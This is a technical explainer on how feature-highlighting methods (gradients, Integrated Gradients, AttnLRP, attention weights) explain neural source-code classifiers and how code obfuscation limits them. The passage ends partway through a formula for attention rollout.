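# Feature highlighting for neural classifiers of source code, and its limits on obfuscated code

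## Code classifiers, highlighted tokens and degrees of obfuscation

A code classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to a piece of code. The label may identify the programmer who probably wrote the code, describe what the code does, or mark it as vulnerable or malicious. Many such classifiers are neural networks, which output numbers without giving reasons for them. Feature highlighting tries to explain a classifier's decision. A highlighting method computes how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, and a viewer colours the code accordingly. In ordinary source code, the coloured parts are often things a programmer can name, such as a library call or a habitual way of writing a loop. In strongly obfuscated code, the method still highlights parts of the text, but a person can hardly follow them.

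### Three tasks

Author attribution matches a program of unknown origin to one of a list of known programmers. It relies on coding style, such as names, data types, loop forms and favourite library functions. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier system that reached 96% accuracy on code from 1,600 entrants in a programming competition, and another that reached at most 61% on fragments of real-world code from 104 programmers. Real-world code is harder to attribute partly because projects differ so much in purpose, which makes a programmer's style hard to separate from what the program does.

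Vulnerability detectors label code as either "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". *VulDeePecker* (2018), an early deep-learning detector, cuts C and C++ programs into short slices and classifies each one. Its main attraction was that no human expert had to define in advance what a flaw looks like. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues rebuilt the system for *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). They trained and tested it on 39,757 slices, of which 10,444 contained a vulnerability, and limited each slice to 50 tokens.

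Malware detectors, which separate malicious programs from harmless ones, often take input other than source code. One Android detector that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt takes a list of the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. Another takes the app's raw bytecode, the compiled instructions that the phone runs, which can number more than half a million in a single app.

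### From text to a probability

The C statement `sum += n--;` adds `n` to `sum` and then lowers `n` by one. A program called a lexer splits it into five tokens: `sum`, `+=`, `n`, `--` and `;`. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary cannot have an entry for every name a programmer might invent, so models built on the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) usually split rare tokens further, into subwords. A common name like `sum` will probably stay whole, while `z81d7e64c05` breaks into several pieces of a few characters each. Each piece then becomes a vector, a list of numbers the network can calculate with. The rebuilt *VulDeePecker* uses 200 numbers per token. A subword model produces scores for pieces of names, so the highlighting tool has to combine them before it can colour a whole token or line.

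A parser turns the same statement into a syntax tree with `+=` at the root, `sum` and `--` as its children, and `n` below the `--`. A concrete syntax tree keeps spacing and semicolons, while an abstract one leaves them out. A tree shows habits that are hidden in a flat list of tokens, such as putting a decrement inside an assignment. Horlboge and colleagues sort the features used in attribution into layout features (such as the width of an indent), lexical features (such as how often `int` occurs) and syntactic features, which come from the tree. Layout is the easiest to remove, since any formatting tool can do it. Changing the tree is harder because replacing one keyword may alter several nodes.

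At the far end of the network comes one raw score per class. The usual last step, the softmax function, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

If three candidate authors have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so the model divides all of the probability among the candidates even if the real author is not one of them.

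### One fragment at four levels

The following program reads a number and prints the sum of all whole numbers from one up to it.

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main() {
    int n, sum = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    while (n > 0)
        sum += n--;
    printf("%d\n", sum);
}
```

Normalised code is code rewritten to a uniform style, with the same behaviour and still readable. Horlboge and colleagues wrote 13 rules for C that do this. Among other things the rules give variables numbered names, put each declaration in its own statement, spell out shorthand such as `+=`, add braces around every loop body, and give `main` two parameters and a final `return`. Applied by hand to the fragment, they produce roughly this:

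```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    int var_0;
    int var_1 = 0;
    scanf("%d", &var_0);
    while (var_0 > 0) {
        var_1 = var_1 + var_0--;
    }
    printf("%d\n", var_1);
    return 0;
}
```

Mild obfuscation renames identifiers and re-encodes literals (the constants and strings written into the code) but keeps the structure of the program. Stunnix, a commercial obfuscator for C and C++, works at this level. In its style the fragment becomes:

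```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main() {
    int z3c1f0a92be, z81d7e64c05 = 0x0;
    scanf("\x25\x64", &z3c1f0a92be);
    while (z3c1f0a92be > 0x0)
        z81d7e64c05 += z3c1f0a92be--;
    printf("\x25\x64\x0a", z81d7e64c05);
}
```

This is unpleasant to read, but a C programmer can work it out in a minute or two. The codes 25 and 64 stand for the characters `%` and `d`, and `scanf`, `while` and `printf` are in their original places. For an author classifier, the mild version is in some ways more informative than the normalised one because it keeps the shared declaration, the `+=` and the loop without braces.

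Heavy obfuscation rewrites the code's structure. The usual research tool for C is Tigress, which takes a C program and returns another C program, so a classifier for source code can still process the result. Its strongest transformation is virtualisation, which replaces a function with custom bytecode and an interpreter that runs it. The body of the fragment becomes a long array of small numbers and an endless loop around a `switch` statement. On each pass, the loop fetches the next number from the array and jumps to the matching handler, which performs one small operation, such as pushing a constant onto a stack or adding the top two values. The fragment's own `while` becomes a jump encoded in the array, so the only visible loop is the interpreter's. The addition `sum += n--` becomes a series of pushes, loads and stores. In an example from the Tigress documentation, a program that only declares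 `x` and executes `x++` becomes 41 bytes of bytecode and seven handlers.

Other transformations hide what virtualisation leaves readable. Tigress' *Encode Literals* replaces a string like `"%d"` with a call to a generated routine that writes the characters one by one when the program runs. Its *Encode External* makes the program look up the address of a library function such as `scanf` at run time and call it through a pointer, so the name no longer appears at the call. Horlboge and colleagues combined these steps and added another, in which the tool generates three random functions and merges them with the program's real ones before virtualising the result. An analyst who opens the file can then directly see only the interpreter's code, as Kinder describes for compiled programs in *Towards Static Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Binaries*.

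The boundaries between these levels are not sharp, and other languages have their own levels. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* compares how well an author classifier works on Python code as written, after a standard formatter has tidied it, and after a minifier has made it as short as possible.

### Two meanings of "normalised"

Researchers also say "normalised" about something quite different: replacing names and constants with placeholders before the code goes into the model. *VulDeePecker* is the standard example. Its input keeps C keywords and well-known library functions but turns other names into `VAR0` or `FUN0`, numbers into `INT0` and strings into `STR0`. In the examples that Warnecke and colleagues print, the numbering starts afresh on every line. The middle of the fragment would then look like this:

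```c
scanf ( STR0 , & VAR0 ) ;
while ( VAR0 > INT0 )
VAR0 += VAR1 -- ;
printf ( STR0 , VAR0 ) ;
```

`VAR0` stands for `n` in the first two lines and `sum` in the last two. `STR0` stands for `"%d"` at the top and `"%d\n"` at the bottom. The text doesn't record what each placeholder replaced, so no compiler could recover the program from it. Rewriting code to a uniform style gives a complete program that behaves as before. From here on, "normalised code" means the rewritten program, and "placeholder code" means the text with placeholders.

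The difference matters when someone interprets a highlight. Warnecke and colleagues discuss a buffer overflow in which a program copies 100 characters into a space for 50. Their highlighting method marks `INT0` and `INT1` tokens as relevant. The network received a string of identical placeholders instead of the buffer sizes, so an analyst who takes these tokens for the two sizes, as is natural with the original source on screen, is mistaken.

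### What a highlight looks like, and who uses one

The basis of a highlight is a list of relevance scores, one for each part of the input. Here is the central statement of the fragment with scores invented for illustration, as they might come from an author classifier:

| Token | `sum` | `+=` | `n` | `--` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.61 | −0.02 |

A token's score is positive if the token counted towards the predicted label and negative if it counted against it. Warnecke and colleagues show positive scores in blue and negative ones in orange, with stronger colour for larger values. In this made-up case, the `--` would be dark blue and everything else pale.

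A highlight explains one prediction on one input, and a small change to the input can change it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Robin* a C program that compares two strings, and a copy in which only the variable names differ. The classifier, which sorts programs by what they do, put both versions into the same class, but only one of the five features that the highlighting method ranked most important was the same in both. Li and colleagues blame the highlighting method. That is plausible, but a single example cannot rule out that the network relied on different features once the names had changed.

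People use highlights for different purposes. A model developer wants to find shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the data without being the reason for it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives an example from Android malware detection. The harmless apps in one dataset came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and the address `play.google.com` was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. The classifier had partly learned to tell the app stores apart. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, the share of them it detected fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy barely changed. That classifier was a linear model, so a developer can read its weights directly, but needs highlighting to get a comparable view of a neural network.

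When a classifier flags a function, a security analyst must decide whether the alarm is real and where to start reading. A forensic examiner who attributes malware to a suspect needs grounds that another expert can check, since a score of 0.67 alone will not carry much weight. The available highlighting methods also depend on access to the model. A developer normally has the whole model, but an outside auditor may only be able to submit code and record the outputs.

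### Faithfulness and legibility

How useful a highlight is to any of these people depends on its faithfulness and its legibility. Faithfulness is how well the highlight reflects what the classifier used, and legibility is whether a person can understand the highlighted code.

A highlight can be faithful to the classifier even if an analyst can learn almost nothing from it. Suppose an author classifier handles the heavily obfuscated fragment, and the highlight falls on ten numbers in the bytecode array: 116, 24, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0. If changing only these numbers makes the classifier name a different author, the highlight is faithful, because the prediction depended on them. But in the `x++` example from Tigress, this sequence means "push the address of a local variable, then push the constant 1", and an analyst can find that out only by first working through the handlers. That effort may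 not carry over to the next file, because by default the tool draws the instruction numbers at random. With an equally faithful highlight on `n--` in the fragment as originally written, an analyst would see at once that this programmer likes to decrement inside an expression.

The opposite failure, a readable explanation that misdescribes the model, is harder to notice. For the buffer overflow mentioned above, Warnecke and colleagues compared two highlighting methods on the same prediction. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, marked the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME, which blanks out random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction, marked the call to `memmove` and counted `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. Both results are easy to read, and an analyst would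 probably prefer LIME's because the overflow happens in the `memmove` call, but that preference is no evidence of what the network used. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible explanation may still misdescribe the model.

A highlight can be faithful and legible even when the classifier relies on the wrong evidence. For example, a faithful, legible highlight on `play.google.com` would reveal a bad classifier.

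Legibility also depends on the reader. Most programmers can't read raw Android bytecode, but Warnecke and colleagues could trace a highlighted run of instructions in the GoldDream malware family to the method that intercepts incoming text messages and calls. The bytecode was tedious to read, but its instruction set is public and the method still had its name, `onReceive`.

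## Token scores computed from gradients

Gradient-based highlighting methods measure how a classifier's output responds to changes in the numbers that represent each token. They need access to the network's internals. They differ mainly in where they take the gradient and what they multiply it by.

### From a token to a score and back

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors, called embeddings, that represent a program's $n$ tokens. Each embedding is a list of $d$ numbers. Let $z_c$ be the raw score of the predicted class. The gradient for token $i$ is a list of $d$ derivatives, one for each number in $x_i$. Each derivative gives the rate at which $z_c$ changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays the same. The derivatives are taken with respect to the embedding rather than the token itself because tokens are discrete, with no intermediate values between, for example,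 `--` and `+=`.

Software computes these derivatives by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but computing a highlight leaves them fixed. One backward pass gives the gradients of all tokens at once. In the rebuilt *VulDeePecker*, a full slice of 50 tokens with 200 numbers each yields 10,000 derivatives. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines a highlight in its most common form as having one number per token, so each token's 200 derivatives have to be reduced to one number.

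Two reductions are common. One takes the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of squares), which is never negative. The other multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, which gives a score with a sign. Here are two tokens with invented three-number embeddings:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Sum of gradient × embedding |
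|---|---|---|---|---|
| `--` | (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| `n` | (1.0, 1.0, 0.0) | (0.9, −0.8, 0.1) | 1.21 | 0.10 |

The token `n` matters more than twice as much as `--` when measured by the length of the gradient, but `--` matters seven times as much as `n` when measured by the sum of products. Both scores are for the same network and prediction, so a highlight labelled only "gradient" is ambiguous.

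The choice of output matters too. A tool can explain the raw score $z_c$ or the probability $p_c$ that softmax makes from it, and the gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

If a token raises the raw scores of all candidate authors equally, its gradient on the raw score is positive, but its gradient on the probability is zero because the token doesn't help tell the authors apart. However, the probability's gradient shrinks towards zero when the classifier is almost certain, which makes it less useful for explaining confident predictions.

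### Where gradients go wrong

The plain gradient measures sensitivity to a very small change in the input. Gradient times input, in the last column of the table, is meant to convert that sensitivity into a contribution to the output. It is exact for a linear function such as $3x_1 + 2x_2$, where the scores are the two terms and add up to the output. Networks are not linear, so the scores can misstate contributions, as two small functions illustrate.

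The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the output is 1 only because $x$ is at least 1. Similarly, when a program contains more than enough evidence of its author, a classifier's output can flatten out, and the tokens that produced that output then receive scores near zero.

For $f(a, b) = ab$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient with respect to each input is the value of the other, which is 1. Gradient times input therefore gives each input a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1, because both inputs get full credit for a result they produce together. Such products are common in transformers, which multiply attention weights by the vectors they apply to.

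### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed to take gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input $x$. For each number $x_i$ in the input, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

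Here $F$ is the output to be explained, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's score is the sum over the $d$ numbers in its embedding.

For $\min(x, 1)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the path consists of the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output. For $ab$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the path consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $\alpha$, which integrates to 0.5 from 0 to 1. The same holds for $b$, so each input gets a score of 0.5 and the total is 1.

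A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. With five steps, the first example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 51 steps it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so far from linear. Each step requires another gradient computation, so Integrated Gradients is much slower than gradient times input.

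The method has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores should add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input. If their sum is far from that change, the program took too few steps.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the total. A method that gave the entire change to the semicolon would also be complete. Sensible methods can also divide the total differently. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives everything to $x_1$, because the smaller input sets the output all along the path. The Shapley method, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

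Their case for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms. If changing a single input changes the prediction, that input must get a nonzero score (the plain gradient fails this for $\min(x,1)$). Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. Inputs that play the same role must get equal scores. They argued that such requirements single out the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it gives four other sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of alternatives. But the axioms concern how scores should behave, and a programmer usually wants to know something else, such as whether rewriting a line would change the prediction. In the example of $ab$, setting $a$ to 0 reduces the output from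 1 to 0, while the score of $a$ is 0.5.

### The baseline for code

An image has a fairly natural baseline, a black picture. Source code has no obvious equivalent, and there are three usual candidates.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector in place of every embedding. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. They acknowledge that a row of zero vectors corresponds to no valid text. Their examples were English questions and translated sentences, and it is an open question whether the reasoning carries over to code, where semicolons are very common and often uninformative.

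Padding tokens, which extend short inputs to a fixed length, at least belong to the classifier's vocabulary. However, a transformer normally ignores padding, so it may never have learned how to respond to padding that it does process. Some software also keeps the padding embedding at zero, which makes the padding baseline identical to the zero baseline.

Models trained to fill in blanks have a mask token. It stands for an unknown token that the network should predict from its neighbours, which is different from the absence of a token. A program made only of masks is also unlike anything in the training data.

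Transformers also take each token's position as input. If the baseline removes a token's identity but keeps its position, the scores describe identity alone. If it removes both, part of a token's score may come from its position in the file.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. A classifier with softmax can't satisfy this for every class. With three candidate authors, for example, at least one has a probability of a third or more on any input, including an empty one. Suppose a vulnerability detector gives the baseline a probability of 0.05 for "vulnerable". If a slice reaches 0.90, the scores divide a change of 0.85 among its tokens. If a harmless slice reaches 0.97 for "not vulnerable", the scores divide up only 0.02, because the baseline already has 0.95 for that class.

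*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice of baseline an open research question, and there is still no settled rule for code. It is sensible to name the baselines used and to compute the scores with at least two. If the darkest lines change, the highlight depends at least partly on the baseline.

### Signs, subwords and lines

A positive score from Integrated Gradients means that the token raised the output along the path from the baseline to the input. It doesn't mean that more of the token would raise the output further, and it is hard to say what more of a `--` would be. The sign also applies to only one class, so a token that counts against the predicted author may count strongly for another candidate. An examiner comparing two suspects therefore needs a highlight for each of them, or one for the difference between their raw scores. A score based on the length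 of the gradient has no sign, so colouring it blue for "evidence in favour" is misleading.

Signs also matter when a tool combines subword scores. Suppose the four pieces of `z81d7e64c05` have scores of 0.20, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.05. Their sum is 0.10, and the sum of their absolute values is 0.50. The plain sum suits a complete method because the scores of all names and symbols still add up to the change in output. But the positive and negative scores partly cancel, so the tool highlights the name only faintly and doesn't show that its pieces had opposite signs.

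Token scores can be added in the same way to score a line. The invented scores for `sum += n--;` (0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.61 and −0.02) add up to 0.82. About three quarters of that comes from the `--`, but a reader who sees only a dark line can't tell. Summing also favours long lines when most scores have the same sign, while taking the mean favours short ones and breaks completeness. Both methods are valid, but the choice can change how lines rank, especially once obfuscation multiplies the number of tokens. Transformers also add special tokens at the start and end of the input, and if these receive relevance, the scores of the coloured lines won't add up to the full change.

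### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they get 6 and 2. For a layer with weights $W_{ij}$ the rule is

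$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of the sum beside it, prevents division by zero. Ideally the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is called conservation, and it plays the part that completeness plays for Integrated Gradients. In practice, the constants inside the network (its biases) absorb some of the relevance.

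The proportional rule doesn't cover everything in a transformer. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the missing operations:

- Where the network multiplies two values, each gets half of the relevance.
- For the softmax that produces attention weights, input $i$ gets $R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\big)$, where $s_i$ is its softmax output. Part of the relevance disappears into a constant, because softmax gives equal weights above zero even when all its inputs are zero.
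- Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, pass relevance through unchanged. The obvious alternative, a linear approximation at the actual input, would lose about 99% of it.

A program doesn't need to apply these rules one by one. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives the compact form $R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$, which is gradient times input with altered derivatives at certain layers. This takes one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients takes dozens or hundreds. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to elementary operations instead of layer types, so a new architecture doesn't need new rules.

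AttnLRP works on one of the two small functions and fails on the other. For $ab$ at $(1, 1)$, its half-and-half rule gives each input 0.5, as Integrated Gradients does. A network can compute $\min(x, 1)$ as $1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$. At $x = 2$ the second term is zero, so AttnLRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and, like the plain gradient, gives $x$ a score of zero.

A deeper problem is that the halving rule's scores depend on the order in which the network multiplies, even when the function stays the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$. If the network computes $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, the rule gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases. The paper also compares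 two small image classifiers that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at just 0.79.

Whether this matters in practice depends on the test. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from film reviews, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. A study by You and colleagues removed one token at a time and correlated the drop in output with the token's score. They included an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the vectors that the weights multiply.

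| Method | Area between curves, Llama 2 (Achtibat and colleagues) | Correlation, short reviews, BERT (You and colleagues) | Correlation, long reviews, BERT (You and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Integrated Gradients satisfies good axioms but does poorly in tests, and its scores on BERT (an early transformer for text) are unrelated to the effect of removing single tokens. AttnLRP comes first in one comparison but does worse than its simpler predecessor in another. Removing single tokens is also an imperfect test, because if two tokens carry the same clue, removing one changes little even though the network uses both. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepFaith* that relevance scores have no ground truth and that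 measures of faithfulness often conflict. These results all come from English text, so they are weak evidence about which method suits a code classifier.

The name "LRP" also covers several different sets of rules. Early versions for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the blocks between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing versions also ignore the encoding of token positions, which breaks conservation of relevance. An analyst who reports LRP scores should therefore say which rules produced them.

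### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two checks for highlights that look convincing but depend little on what the network learned. In one, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the highlights before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its highlights with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Highlights that barely change can't explain what the network learned.

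Plain gradients passed the test because they changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture from a randomised network as from a trained one. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is. Token embeddings could have a similar effect in code. A token with a long embedding vector may keep a large score whatever the network's weights are, and a viewer that shows only the strength of the colour would hide the scrambled signs.

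Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the test images. When a picture has a single object in the middle, a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and similar highlights are then not a flaw in the method. They built tasks in which the correct highlight differed from what a random network would pick out. One used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two decided the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation also passed, and it marked the correct object. The check is still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model. It is a weak check, because although failing it on a well-chosen task is a bad sign, passing shows only that the highlight depends on the model in some way.

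### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a score about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases a little, or whether it reacts to the feature at all.

Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. Here, linear means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley's averaging, are both complete and linear. The theorems assume that features vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood the user cares about. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave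 in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of a few straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

Under these assumptions, the class contains a model with any given combination of score and behaviour near the input. For example, suppose there is one feature, the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Take two functions that are both 0 at 0 and 1 at 2, but have slopes of 1 and −1 near 2. Completeness requires the score to be $f(2) - f(0) = 1$ for both, so the user can't tell from the score which function they have. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, and the result also holds for groups of features, including the $d$ numbers of a token's embedding.

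The main theorem puts this in terms of a test with two possible answers. Let specificity be the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then for any rule based only on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee more than that trade-off.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem extends beyond worst-case models that training may never produce. First, for the simple family $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the function at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well the scores could be used to predict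 the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on images. The networks were small and none of them read code, so the size of the problem for code classifiers remains uncertain, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who uses a score to predict such effects.

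The theorems don't directly cover AttnLRP, because its scores depend on how a network does its calculation as well as on the function it computes. That is little reason to prefer AttnLRP, since the theorems don't cover plain gradients either. Plain gradients provably detect whether a model reacts to a sufficiently small change in its input, but this is less helpful for code, because a tiny shift in an embedding doesn't correspond to any edit a programmer could make.

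*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Tokens in code are strongly correlated (an opening bracket almost always has a closing one), so token scores have this problem too. Adding up the scores by line afterward doesn't solve it, because the method has still scored each token separately.

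An analyst can still ask a precise question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a fairly smooth model reacts to small changes in any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A line of code usually has far fewer interesting edits to test. An analyst who sees a darkly highlighted `--` can rewrite `sum += n--;` as two statements and classify the program again, using the score as a hint about where to look. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients in this way on a network that analysed molecules. Several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. This seemed odd, so the researchers inspected the architecture and found that it did not combine atom and bond information properly.

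## Token scores read from attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights every time it classifies a program, so a highlighting tool can read them without computing gradients. The weights give how much each token's vector draws from the others within a layer. They are a popular basis for highlights because they take little extra computation, but a token's weight within one layer doesn't measure its influence on the label.

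### The attention formula

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how strongly tokens connect, and values carry the information that passes between them. With one row per token in $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad H = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and softmax works on each row separately. The entry $A_{ij}$ is an attention weight, the share that token $i$'s new vector takes from token $j$'s value. A layer runs several such calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. CodeBERT, a transformer pretrained on source code and the basis of many code classifiers, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one program yields 144 matrices of weights.

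Take the tokens `n`, `--` and `;`, with $d_k = 4$ and invented numbers. Suppose the query of `n` has dot products of 0, 2.2 and 3.6 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 0, 1.1 and 1.8. Their exponentials are about 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. If the dot products are 0, 1.4 and 1.4 for `--`, and 0, 0 and 1.4 for `;`, the same steps give the other two rows:

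| Row | Weight on `n` | Weight on `--` | Weight on `;` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `--` | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| `;` | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Column sum | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

### From a matrix to one score per token

Every row adds up to 1, so only the columns can tell tokens apart. The usual score for token $i$ adds up its column and then adds up the heads of a layer:

$$r_i = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A_{h,j,i}$$

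In the example, the semicolon gets the darkest colour. The order of the indices is easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) prints the sum with $i$ and $j$ swapped. Taken literally, that formula would give every token a score equal to the number of heads.

These scores are never negative, and they aren't specific to any class, so an examiner comparing two suspects would get the same highlight for both. Gradients can give a separate one for each.

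Token scores are never negative, so adding them up over a line strongly favours long lines. The average column sum in a head is exactly 1, so with 12 heads the average token scores 12. If all the weights were equal, a line of 20 tokens would score 240 and a line of five tokens would score 60. An obfuscated name that splits into many subwords can therefore darken a line by itself.

Some tools use a single row instead of all rows. CodeBERT classifiers usually make their prediction from the final vector of a special start token, so that token's row is the natural choice. In models that read from left to right, only the last token can attend to the whole input. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) therefore takes the last token's row, sums it over heads but not layers, and adds up the weights by line. In the example, `n` and `--` both score 0.25 in the row for `;`, but `--` has a much higher column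 sum. In left-to-right models, column sums are also biased toward early tokens, which appear in more rows than late ones. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) corrects for this by averaging over the rows in which a token can appear.

Token scores also depend on which layer the weights come from. In the first layer, each vector still represents a single token and its position, so a weight on `--` applies to that token. But CodeBERT has another 11 layers before the decision. The last layer is closer to the decision, but by then the vector at the position of `--` contains information from all over the program. Pintore and colleagues compared the two layers on a vulnerability detector, measuring overlap with known vulnerable lines on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.121 for the first layer and 0.099 for the last. When the detector was trained on a different dataset, the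 overlaps were 0.128 and 0.091.

Attention rollout combines all the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

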